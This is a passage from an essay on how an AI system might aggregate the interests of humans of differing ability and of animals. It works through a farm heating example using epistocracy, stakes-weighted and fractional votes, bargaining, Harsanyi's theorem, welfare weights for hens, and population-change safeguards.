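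One remedy is to give the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain too many racists, which would be hard to test, or that its members might share a bias nobody has thought of. He assumes that political power needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject. On that assumption, the extra votes are unjustified because it is reasonable to suspect a hidden bias, even if the suspicion is wrong. On the farm, an ordinary adult might reasonably suspect that the enhanced adult has forgotten what a cold bedroom is like for a child.

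Ingham and Wiens generalize this argument in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. They show that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate, so a competence test could itself create the problem Estlund describes.

Estlund also accuses epistocrats of assuming that an expert is entitled to be the boss. Brennan replies that he is instead arguing that incompetent people should not have power over others. That principle could justify taking power away from the worst-informed voters. But the remaining voters would still rule everyone else, and Estlund can ask what justifies their power.

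Another reply is that Estlund's standard is too strict, because a reasonable person could suspect hidden biases in any electorate or parliament. Estlund accepts part of this. He says his argument also rules out defending equal votes on the ground that some group has special insight, and that he isn't committed to equal voting power in every case. He is inclined to defend excluding children, but admits that their exclusion often rests on the kind of comparison he rejects. He leaves that problem unsolved, and it matters a great deal for a group that includes children and impaired adults.

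Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of epistocracy that avoids the demographic objection. Voters can choose representatives more capable than themselves while keeping an equal say in who represents them. The farm's residents could similarly elect the enhanced adult to manage the heating and later vote that adult out. The hens could not vote, so their interests would still need separate protection.

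### Being overruled for one's own good

Competence can also be a reason to overrule people for their own benefit. Courts sometimes stop adults with severe impairments from signing contracts that would ruin them. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asks whether enhanced people could treat ordinary adults the same way. His argument requires only that enhanced people be better at looking after ordinary people's interests, not that they have a higher moral status.

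Wikler points out that the competence a person needs depends on how society arranges its tasks. This challenges the obvious reply that ordinary adults are competent enough to run their own lives, however clever their neighbours are. Someone who manages well in a simple farming community might get into serious trouble in a modern city, with its loans, leases and insurance policies. Ordinary adults can cope with these because people of ordinary ability designed them. An enhanced majority might design contracts suited to enhanced minds, and ordinary adults would then make ruinous mistakes. If preventing such mistakes justifies overruling impaired people now, it would seem to justify overruling ordinary adults in that society.

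One answer is that the enhanced majority would have caused much of this incompetence and could reduce it by offering simpler contracts. It would have to accept some inconvenience, as a city does when it builds ramps. The supported decision-making described earlier follows the same principle, since it requires others to help a person decide before they consider deciding for them. Any power to overrule could also be limited to particular decisions, since a person who can't understand an enhanced lawyer's contract may still know where they want to live.

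*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it makes up for a person's unreliability and obeying the expert doesn't leave that person with very similar problems. An ordinary adult who can't assess a contract may also be unable to tell whether an enhanced guardian is honest or competent. Outside checks on the guardian could reduce this problem, but ordinary people would need to understand the results.

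These replies protect impaired people as well as ordinary adults. Anyone who would demand a simpler contract from an enhanced majority should be willing to offer one to a neighbour with an intellectual disability.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. They reject extra votes for technical expertise because knowing more does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still influence the result by persuading others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes suit national elections, where everyone has roughly similar stakes. Where stakes differ more, equal votes let a majority with little to gain impose a great loss on a minority.

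Their main theorem concerns votes between two options. In its simplest form, each individual gets as many votes as the difference between their gains from the two options, and votes for the one that is better for them. The winner is then always the option with the larger total gain. On the farm, with proxies voting for the hens, the results are:

| Choice | Votes on each side | Winner |
|---|---|---|
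| House or barn | House 30, barn 40 | Barn |
| Laboratory or barn | Laboratory 30, barn 47 | Barn |
| Laboratory or house | Laboratory 26, house 33 | House |

The margins of 10, 17 and 7 are the differences between the plain sums of 53, 43 and 36. An individual's number of votes depends on the options being compared. An ordinary adult has three votes between the house and the barn, but none between the laboratory and the barn, since both are worth 1 to that adult. The general theorem also covers rules that give extra value to the interests of the worse off.

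An AI that knows the stakes may still need a vote because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers. For example, a new road matters most to the people who live beside it, but some of them may want it and others may not. This argument works less well for hens. Whoever estimates how much a warm barn matters to a hen has usually worked out whether the hen wants one, so the proxy's vote adds little.

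Stakes-weighted voting also depends on measuring stakes fairly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would derive stakes from a theory of justice rather than from strength of feeling alone. That prevents people from gaining votes by complaining loudly, but the residents must then agree on the theory. Like the plain sum, the method doesn't protect others from a being that stands to gain enormously, such as Nozick's utility monster.

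Brighouse and Fleurbaey would split the votes of people who can't represent themselves well. A child would cast a share that reflected the child's competence, and a trustee would cast the rest, so the child's interests would keep their full share of power. They would not always choose parents as trustees, and they suggest that the whole electorate could represent children on major political questions. They would ignore differences in ability above a threshold of competence, because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank people by ability.

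### Fractional votes for children

In *The Child as Democratic Citizen*, the political scientist Andrew Rehfeld (2011) argues that children lack the political maturity to be full voters, but that taking part in politics would help them develop it. He would give 12-year-olds a seventh of a vote and add another seventh each year, reaching a full vote at 18. A 2004 proposal in California would have given 14-year-olds a quarter of a vote and 16-year-olds half a vote. An opinion piece in the Daily Bruin (2004) compared it to the "three-fifths compromise" in the United States Constitution, which counted each enslaved person as a fraction of a person. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because that compromise gave political power to slaveholders, while the children would have cast their own votes.

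Weinstock (2021), in *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?*, raises several better objections. It isn't clear that a 12-year-old has only a seventh of the political skill of an average adult, even if that is true in comparison with an ideal citizen. Children may know little about politics partly because they can't vote, which gives schools and parties little reason to inform them. Fractional votes would do little to change this, because they would give children so little voting power. Canada had about 400,000 12-year-olds in 2019, and with a seventh of a vote each they would have had the voting power of about 57,000 adults.

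Weinstock also argues that if votes should grow as abilities develop, they should shrink when abilities decline in old age. And if less able children deserve smaller votes, it is hard to see why better-educated adults don't deserve larger ones, as Mill thought they did. Rehfeld could reply that everyone passes through childhood, so fractional votes based on age leave people equal over their whole lives. But that reply doesn't justify giving a fractional vote to the impaired adult, who might never get a full one.

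Others propose different ways to make up for children's missing votes. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), who favour proxy votes for parents, describe a proposal by Nicholas Stephanopoulos to multiply the votes of people aged 18 to 29 by about 1.7 in an average district. Fishkin, in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, insists on equal votes for all voters and would lower the voting age to 14. This avoids fractional votes but leaves children under 14 dependent on the goodwill of others.

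### Voting with an intellectual disability

Many countries have taken the vote away from adults under guardianship, and courts disagree about when this is acceptable. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man under partial guardianship because of manic depression. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting, so he lost his vote without any judge considering whether he was able to use it. The court ruled that a country can't take away someone's vote just because a mental disability has led to partial guardianship, and must at least assess the individual first.

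The same court accepted an individual assessment in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021). Spanish judges had removed the vote from a young woman with an intellectual disability after concluding that she knew little about politics and that others could easily influence her. The European court found that this didn't violate her rights. The UN committee on disability rights takes a stricter view. It said in *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013) that removing the vote because of a disability is discrimination even after an individual assessment.

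Spain had changed its law before the 2021 ruling. A reform passed in December 2018 ended the removal of voting rights on grounds of disability and restored the vote to about 100,000 people. They could vote in the April 2019 general election, with whatever support they needed.

Spain's approach seems better than individual tests. Many voters without disabilities also know little about politics and are easy to influence, but judges don't test them. Under Weinstock's principle of minimal realism, a society shouldn't exclude people for failing a standard that many of its voters would also fail. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with milder disabilities, though they think people who can't assess their own interests at all will inevitably be excluded.

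A carer might control how a disabled person votes, but this will rarely change the result among millions of voters. It is more likely to change the result on the farm, where the impaired adult has one of only ten human votes, so the AI would need the safeguards for supporters and proxies described earlier.

### When better predictions bring more influence

An AI might also give less weight to less able beings without any rule about competence. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study an AI that serves several parties who disagree about what will happen and what they want. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Each party judges the policies by its own beliefs.

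In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which is effectively a bet on the cake's colour. Critch and Russell prove that a robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's gains can't carry it out.

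They also prove that under any Pareto-optimal policy, each party's weight changes according to the formula

current weight = starting weight × probability that the party gave to what the AI has observed

Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red, and Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake.

These changes compound. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives each day's events a probability of 0.8 while the other gives them 0.5. The ratio between their weights grows by a factor of 1.6 a day, so after five days it is about 10 to 1. On the farm, suppose the enhanced adult gives each day's events 0.8 and everyone else, or their proxies, gives them 0.5. After one day, the enhanced adult's gains have 1.6 times the weight of everyone else's. The laboratory then scores 54 to the barn's 53, so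 the AI heats the laboratory.

This goes further than extra votes, because poor predictions reduce how much a being's gains count, even if the predictions had nothing to do with heating. The hens could lose their heat because their proxy was bad at predicting the price of corn.

The usual defence of such a policy is that everyone prefers it in advance, but their agreement may rest on a mistake. If Alice is right about the cake, the bet gives Bob an expected value of only 0.1 × 30 = 3, compared with 20 from sharing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. The defence is even weaker for small children, who can't understand such a bet, and for hens, which can't agree to one.

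### Keeping the weights from shifting

The simplest protection is to use the same forecast for everyone. Critch and Russell show that if all the parties share the same beliefs, their weights stay fixed. The AI could publish its best forecast, invite the residents and proxies to challenge it, and then use the resulting forecast to estimate everyone's gains. A proxy's poor forecasting would then no longer reduce the weight given to a hen's preferences.

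People who still disagreed with the forecast would lose the chance to bet on their own beliefs. Alice and Bob would each get 20 from sharing the cake instead of the 27 they had expected. This loss seems justified because it protects those who can't judge a bet. Competent adults could still bet their own money, but they shouldn't be able to bet how much anyone's warmth counts.

Critch and Russell suggest that future work should help parties share information before they agree on a policy, perhaps in exchange for adjusted weights. That could be a fair trade between companies or governments. But if the hens' proxy had to give up some of the hens' weight to get a good weather forecast, the hens would again lose influence because they know less. Proxies should get the information they need without giving up any weight.

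A minimum weight would be a less reliable safeguard. If the AI capped the enhanced adult's weight at twice everyone else's, the laboratory would still win, because a ratio of about 1.57 is enough. The designer would have to know the gains in advance to set a limit that protected the hens.

Nobody has to program these shifts, since any policy that is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own differing beliefs will contain them. An inspector could test for them by giving the AI two records of the farm that differ only in which party better predicted matters unrelated to heating. If the AI heated the barn in one case and the laboratory in the other, it would be weighting the parties' gains by their skill at prediction.

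## Combining everything into one decision

Once designers have settled who counts, how much each being gains and how much weight those gains get, the AI still needs a rule for combining these judgments into one choice. The farm example has mostly used a plain sum. Other rules can give different answers, and some need much less information.

### Majority vote

A vote needs only each being's favourite plan, so nobody has to compare a hen's warmth with a child's on a common scale. In the earlier votes, the barn won with 20 of 30 votes when the hens' proxies took part, and the house won with 9 of 10 when only the humans voted. The Borda count, which standard language model training roughly follows, also favours the barn when the hens take part. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen resident prefers the barn to a randomly chosen rival plan 77% of the time, the house 48% of the time and the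 laboratory 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over those that a smaller group strongly wants.

A vote counts the same however much is at stake. Suppose the next decision is between a lamp worth 0.01 to each hen and medicine worth 500 to the impaired adult. The lamp would add only 0.2 points in total, but it would win by 20 votes to 10 even if every human voted for the medicine. The hens' proxies could outvote the humans on every question in which the hens had even a slight interest. Excluding the hens would prevent this, but the humans could then ignore the hens' interests completely.

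### Helping the worst off first

Leximin compares how the worst-off being fares under each plan and chooses the plan that is best for that being. If there is a tie, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. If all 30 residents start at the same level, their gains settle the matter:

| Plan | Gains, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0 for 23 beings, 1 for six, 30 for one |
| House | 0 for 20 beings, 4 for seven, 5 for three |
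| Barn | 0 for one being, 1 for six, 2 for 22, 3 for one |

The worst-off being gains nothing under any of the plans, so the first comparison is a tie. The second-worst-off being gains 1 from heating the barn and nothing from the other two plans, so the AI heats the barn.

This result depends heavily on the equal start. If the hens begin just a tenth of a point better off than the humans, the AI heats the house. The worst-off being under the barn plan is then the enhanced adult, who stays at zero, while under the house plan nobody ends up below 0.1. (If the enhanced adult starts far above everyone else, the hens' lead has to be more than 1 point.)

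Hens could also start far below everyone else if their welfare range is narrow and the AI compares levels on a common scale. Leximin would then give the hens a gain of 0.01 each before it gave the humans anything. Less extreme rules that favour the worse off would also tend to favour the hens. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, report that the philosophers Oscar Horta and Catia Faria accept this implication and think it would require veganism and a large shift of resources towards animals. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed giving animals a lower weight to avoid such a shift, but Faria considers that incompatible with egalitarianism. Someone who thinks species have equal ranges can avoid the problem more easily, because a hen that lives well for a hen is then not badly off.

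### Dividing the budget by bargaining

So far the AI has had to heat one building. Suppose it can now divide the budget, and each building's benefits are proportional to its share. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers with equal power should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. If l, h and b are the shares of the laboratory, house and barn, and nobody gets any heat without an agreement, the product is

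(30l + 4h) × (l + 4h + b)⁶ × (5h + 2b)² × (5h + 3b) × (2b)²⁰

The five factors stand for the enhanced adult, the six ordinary adults, the two children, the impaired adult and the 20 hens. The product is largest when the barn gets about 91% of the budget, the house 6% and the laboratory 3%.

We can check this by adding up the percentages by which a little more heat would raise each being's gain. At these shares, an extra 1% of the budget for the barn raises each hen's gain by about 1.1%, which adds up to 22% across the 20 hens. Including the humans' percentages brings the total to 30%. An extra 1% for the house or the laboratory also gives a total of 30%, so moving heat between buildings cannot improve the result.

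Without the hens, the last factor disappears and the house gets the whole budget, although the enhanced adult would gain 30 points from the laboratory. With that allocation, an extra 1% of the budget adds 10% in total if it goes to the house, 9% if to the laboratory and 2.9% if to the barn.

Nash's rule needs no common scale, because multiplying all of one being's gains by a thousand multiplies every product by the same amount and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. This makes it useful when nobody can compare a hen's pleasure with a person's. But the rule also makes no use of such a comparison when one is available, much as normalised totals don't. The hens get 91% because there are 20 of them, and they would get the same share even if they hardly felt the cold. If one representative bargained for all 20 with the power of a single resident, the barn would get about 13% and the house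 87%.

### Who can afford to walk away

The bargain also depends on what happens if there is no agreement, which economists call the disagreement point. Assuming zero for everyone is generous, because the humans own the boiler and would probably heat the house if talks failed. An ordinary adult who can count on 4 points from the house will reject any other division, since all the others give that adult less.

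| Who bargains, and what happens without a deal | Laboratory | House | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, no heat for anyone | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| Ten humans and one representative for the hens, no heat for anyone | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Ten humans, no heat for anyone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 30, the humans heat the house | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, every hen has a seat and equal bargaining power, but the hens still get nothing. They have nothing to offer in return for heat and no way to make the others worse off for refusing it. The impaired adult and the children are in the same position, and stay warm only because the other adults want to heat the same building. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out animals and people born with severe impairments. A designer who finds that unacceptable can set the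 disagreement point by what would be fair instead of what the strong could impose, but then the designer has made most of the moral judgments before the bargaining starts.

Other disagreement points reward people who are willing to do harm. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes the lottery problem mentioned earlier more fully. Delegates for all of humanity negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote. The lottery never takes place, but each delegate has to treat even one vote for a terrible outcome as a real chance that the outcome will happen.

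Suppose one of the farm's ordinary adults hates all the others and would impose a loss of 300 points on each of them if he won such a lottery. Any other winner would choose their own favourite plan. With 30 equal tickets, each of the other residents would lose between about 7 and 9 points on average. If he offers to settle for a guaranteed loss of 5 points each, they all do better by accepting. He gets this concession only because he wants to hurt them, since a neighbour who merely wanted a warm house would have no such threat to bargain with.

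One commenter on the post objects that true fanatics are rare, and that few people would still want to torture others after careful reflection. Cederborg replies that the procedure gives the most influence to the members most determined to hurt others, whatever group the AI serves. Dropping the lottery isn't enough, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about another person only if the preference shows concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it.

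This would remove the hateful neighbour's threat, and it could protect hens from anyone who wanted them to suffer. It wouldn't get the barn heated, because the AI would still count the humans' wish for a warm house, which isn't a preference about the hens.

### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

Harsanyi's theorem is the main formal argument for adding up gains instead of voting or bargaining. It makes three assumptions about gambles, such as a coin toss between two heating plans:

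1. Each individual's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so numbers can represent them and a gamble is worth the average of its possible results.
2. The collective preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is the collective.

The third assumption means that the collective value of a gamble depends only on what the gamble is worth to each individual. To each individual, a coin toss between two plans is worth the average of what the two plans are worth. By the second assumption, the coin toss's collective value must also be the average of the plans' collective values. A rule that always preserves averages in this way must be linear, so collective value is a weighted sum of individual values, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice.

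Other rules can override a unanimous preference. For example, a blanket is worth 10 to whichever of the farm's two children gets it, but only 1 to each if it is cut in half. If both start at zero, leximin ranks cutting the blanket above giving it to either child. Under the second assumption, the collective must then also prefer cutting it to tossing a coin for it. But both children would rather toss the coin, which is worth 5 to each on average.

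The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second assumption leaves out fairness. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, giving the whole blanket to one child is just as good as tossing a coin for it, but most parents would disagree. The theorem is also hard to apply to hens, because nobody has shown that their choices between gambles satisfy the axioms. A designer therefore has to supply numbers for them, and those numbers will reflect the designer's view of what is good for a hen.

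The three assumptions do not restrict the weights. Earlier examples used different weights to put each of the three plans first, and the theorem allows all of those weights. A stronger third assumption, that the collective must prefer a plan that benefits somebody and harms nobody, would require every weight to be above zero, but would still allow a weight as small as 0.0001.

In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who chooses as if they had the same chance of being anyone. If "anyone" means any of the farm's 30 residents, the observer expects 1.77 points from the barn, 1.43 from the house and 1.2 from the laboratory. If it means only the ten humans, the observer expects 4.3 from the house and 1.3 from the barn. The argument gives equal weight to everyone the observer might be, but it doesn't determine who that should include.

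### Animals in welfare economics

Economists use social welfare functions to rank policies by everyone's welfare, but they have nearly always counted only humans. *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1992) is an early exception. It combines simple models of farming and animal research with ethical rules that count the animals' own welfare and numbers. It concludes that even where using animals is morally acceptable, an unregulated market produces too many food animals and research that uses animals too heavily.

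Dusel and Wieck reviewed 73 publications on counting animals in policy evaluation. Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich ask experts how far each type of farm violates the "five freedoms", a standard list of animal needs, and then scale the results by the number of neurons in each species' cortex. Kevin Kuruc and Jonathan McFadden assume, without measuring animals' conditions, that farm animals' lives are bad on balance, and use the poverty line of $1.90 a day to put a money value on this. Marc Fleurbaey and Christy Leppanen object to measuring only pleasure and suffering, which may matter more to humans than to some other species, and suggest letting each species' own preferences determine how much different goods count.

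Estimates vary enormously with these choices. Those that Dusel and Wieck collected put a chicken's capacity for welfare between 0.000003 and 0.332 of a human's, a difference of about a hundred thousand times. If a warm barn improves each hen's welfare by 6% of its own range, as in the earlier calculation, the barn scores 13.4 with Espinosa and Treich's figure of 0.0035 and about 53 with the highest estimate.

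Espinosa and Treich are dissatisfied with one result of their own method. Even if a pig and a human were known to feel equally bad, the neuron count would make the pig's suffering count for less. They suggest adjusting the figure in such cases. The problem arises because they measure how an animal is doing separately from how much it can feel, so a multiplier meant to correct the size of the feeling works like a lower moral status.

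*Animal Welfare Economics* (2011) warns of a different problem, double counting when people are altruistic towards animals. If the farm's adults enjoy seeing contented hens, that pleasure is their own gain and belongs in the sum. But if they would pay for a warm barn purely for the hens' sake, adding that payment to the hens' 40 points counts the hens' warmth twice. It would also give more to animals that people happen to like.

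Government practice lags far behind this research. Dusel and Wieck note that officials in the European Union and Britain describe how some policies affect animals, but usually don't put those effects on the same scale as the costs to farmers. No government yet uses a social welfare function that includes animals.

### Rights and minimum guarantees

A sum lets many small gains outweigh one enormous loss. In the earlier case, the impaired adult would die in an unheated house, so heating the house scores 538. If the barn held 263 hens instead of 20, heating the barn would score 539, and the AI would let him die to keep the hens comfortable.

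Designers can prevent this by limiting which plans the sum may choose from. Baum and Slavkovik describe a procedure in which a machine evaluates its options, removes the impermissible ones and chooses among the rest. If one of the limits is that no plan may let a resident die of cold, the AI has to heat the house, however many hens there are. Designers still have to choose whom the limit protects. If it also protects the hens, and they would die without heat, every plan breaks the limit and the AI needs a second rule. Baum and Slavkovik mention choosing the least objectionable option, asking for outside input or putting off the decision, though putting it off would be the worst of the three on a freezing night.

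Minimum guarantees are a milder kind of limit, and they can reduce the total surprisingly little. Suppose the AI can divide the budget but must give at least a fifth each to the house and the barn. With equal weights, the house gets its fifth, the barn gets the rest, and the total falls from 53 to 51. If each hen has a weight of 0.3, the barn gets its fifth, the house gets the rest, and the total falls from 43 to 39.4. The guarantee protects whichever group the weights would otherwise leave with nothing, which is a good reason to include one when people disagree about the weights.

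Blackorby and Donaldson show that a concern for total welfare can itself support such rules. They argue that markets alone won't reach the ethical optimum, so "bills of rights" for farm animals and standards for research are necessary. These rights are a means of increasing total welfare, so they would be open to revision if something else increased it more, unlike rights that hold regardless of their effect on the total.

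### Treating humans and animals separately

Some people would use one rule for humans and another for animals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick discusses a view he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which allows animals, but never humans, to be sacrificed for a greater total benefit. This view matches many people's intuitions, but it needs a reason to treat humans differently from all other animals, and the objections to using species membership as a moral criterion apply fully to it. Nozick thought it gave animals too little protection.

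A designer could instead give each group its own budget. On the farm, the AI might heat the house one winter and the barn the next. Then no single decision requires comparing a hen's gain with a child's. In 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described a similar plan to divide its money between worldviews in which mainly humans matter and worldviews in which animals also have substantial weight.

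Separate budgets don't fully avoid the comparison, because somebody has to decide how large each budget is. They can also be wasteful. With equal weights, alternating between the two buildings averages 48 points a winter, compared with 53 for always heating the barn. If each hen has a weight of 0.3, alternating averages 34, compared with 43 for always heating the house. But alternating never leaves either group without heat for more than one winter in a row, and the arrangement could last through a long disagreement about the weights.

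### When the weights are uncertain

An AI that is unsure how much hens count can average the possible weights, as it did earlier for the enhanced adult. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a hen's gain counts as much as a human's and a 20% chance that it counts a fifth as much. The average weight is then 0.84, and the barn scores 46.6, which is higher than the house's score.

This answer depends on the AI's seemingly arbitrary choice to fix the human weight at 1 and let the hens' weight vary. It could just as well fix the hens' weight at 1. The human weight would then have an 80% chance of being 1 and a 20% chance of being 5, for an average of 1.8. With that average, the house scores 77.4 and the barn scores 63.4, so the house wins, although the AI's beliefs haven't changed. Researchers call this the two envelopes problem.

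A designer can answer that the human weight should be held fixed, because both views agree about how much a human's gain matters and differ only over the hen's. That seems reasonable if the second view is that hens count for less than most animal advocates think, but less convincing if it is that humans have a special importance that advocates of equality have missed. Before using an average, the AI should at least check whether changing which weight is held fixed changes the decision.

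The AI can also look for decisions that don't depend on the exact weights. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, argue that we can't in practice align an AI perfectly with everyone's welfare, but that we can work out a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. On the farm, the AI could rank one plan above another only if the first is better at every weight a reasonable person might defend.

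Suppose repairing the barn's broken window would give each hen half a point, while a porch lamp for the same price would give each human a tenth of a point. The repair is better at any hen weight above 0.1, so unitarians and most defenders of hierarchy can support it. The house also ranks above the laboratory as long as the enhanced adult's weight is below 1.27. The hens' weight doesn't affect this ranking because neither plan affects the hens. The barn and the house remain unranked because their order changes within the range of weights that people defend.

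The AI still has to heat something, and it can choose the option that limits its largest possible mistake. If a hen's weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 and every human's weight is 1, heating only the house could fall short of the best plan by up to 10 points, and heating only the barn by up to 22. If the budget is divisible, giving about 31% to the barn and 69% to the house limits the shortfall to about 7 points at any weight in the range. This method doesn't require probabilities, but it is sensitive to the ends of the range, so anyone who wants more heat for the house has a reason to argue for extending the range down to 0.01.

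### Changing who is there to be counted

People can also change the result by changing the population. On the farm, selling six of the hens for slaughter lowers the barn's total to 41, so the AI heats the house instead. If the enhanced adult could make one copy with the same tastes, the laboratory's total would rise to 66, ahead of the barn's 53 and the house's 47.

Baum points out in his paper on manipulating societal values that governments already try to change the makeup of their populations. Israel has long pursued a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and many countries have forcibly sterilised members of particular groups. If AI systems gained standing, someone could mass-produce allies by copying software onto new hardware. Baum also imagines a country that builds an extremely powerful AI to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival that had spent its money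 on weapons could kill that country's people, and the AI would then follow the values of the survivors.

An AI that counts only the values of people alive today also builds the results of past violence into its decisions. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. If colonisers had not killed so many of them, an AI that combined everyone's values might give more weight to animals.

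Some changes to a society's values are good, such as those from moral education or from giving women the vote. Baum argues that designers need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Like the opening decision on who counts, that standard can't come from society's combined values. For example, if only the living have standing, killing opponents doesn't break the counting rule, since the dead have no votes to count. The rule against killing them has to come from somewhere else, such as the law or an ethical theory that forbids killing whatever the majority thinks.

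Baum suggests, among other options, a hybrid system that mainly maximises total experienced welfare and follows people's values where doing so doesn't reduce the total much. This would make manipulating opinions less useful. But total welfare also depends on how many beings there are, as the sold hens and the copied adult show, so the hybrid would need its own protection against changes in population.

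An AI that maximises a total might make such changes without anyone asking it to. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains that adding up welfare leads to the "Repugnant Conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that lives very well. For example, 2,000 hens with a welfare of 0.1 each have a total of 200, twice the total of 20 hens with a welfare of 5 each. The same reasoning implies that if farm animals have lives worth living, people should breed and eat more of them.

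Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each individual's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 1, the 20 hens score 80 and the 2,000 score −1,800, so the smaller flock is better. But adding 100 hens with a welfare of 0.5 scores −50, while adding ten suffering hens with a welfare of −1 scores only −20, so under this rule, adding the ten suffering hens is better.

Moret proposes a simpler safeguard for the sentientist version of coherent extrapolated volition. At each moment, the AI should do what best fulfils the extrapolated wishes of the sentient beings that already exist. New beings join the group once they exist. If the AI instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those, and neglect everybody else. Under Moret's rule, it can create such minds only if the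 beings already in the group want it to. Those beings would know that the newcomers would soon have influence too.

This stops the AI from choosing its own supporters, but it doesn't stop a dominant group of existing members from creating minds that agree with them. It also gives no direct weight to beings who don't exist yet. Moret expects the AI to rescue any new being that suffers, because that being's wishes count as soon as it exists. Rescue may come soon enough for a long-lived animal, but it does little for one that lives only a few painful minutes.

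Designers could close some of these gaps by treating welfare and voting power separately. A copied adult's pain would count in full, but the original and the copy would share one vote, so nobody could win elections by copying themselves. If a plan would change the population, the AI could also judge it by its effects on everyone already present and any suffering of those it would create. If each hen would lose 10 points by being killed, selling six of them and heating the house would score 43 − 60 = −17, far below the barn's 53.

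That works only if the AI considers the sale before it happens. If the owner sells some of the hens in autumn and waits until winter to ask about heating, the AI will find 14 hens, compare 41 points with 43, and heat the house. Giving the remaining hens a higher weight could correct the result, but only if the AI knew why the others were missing.
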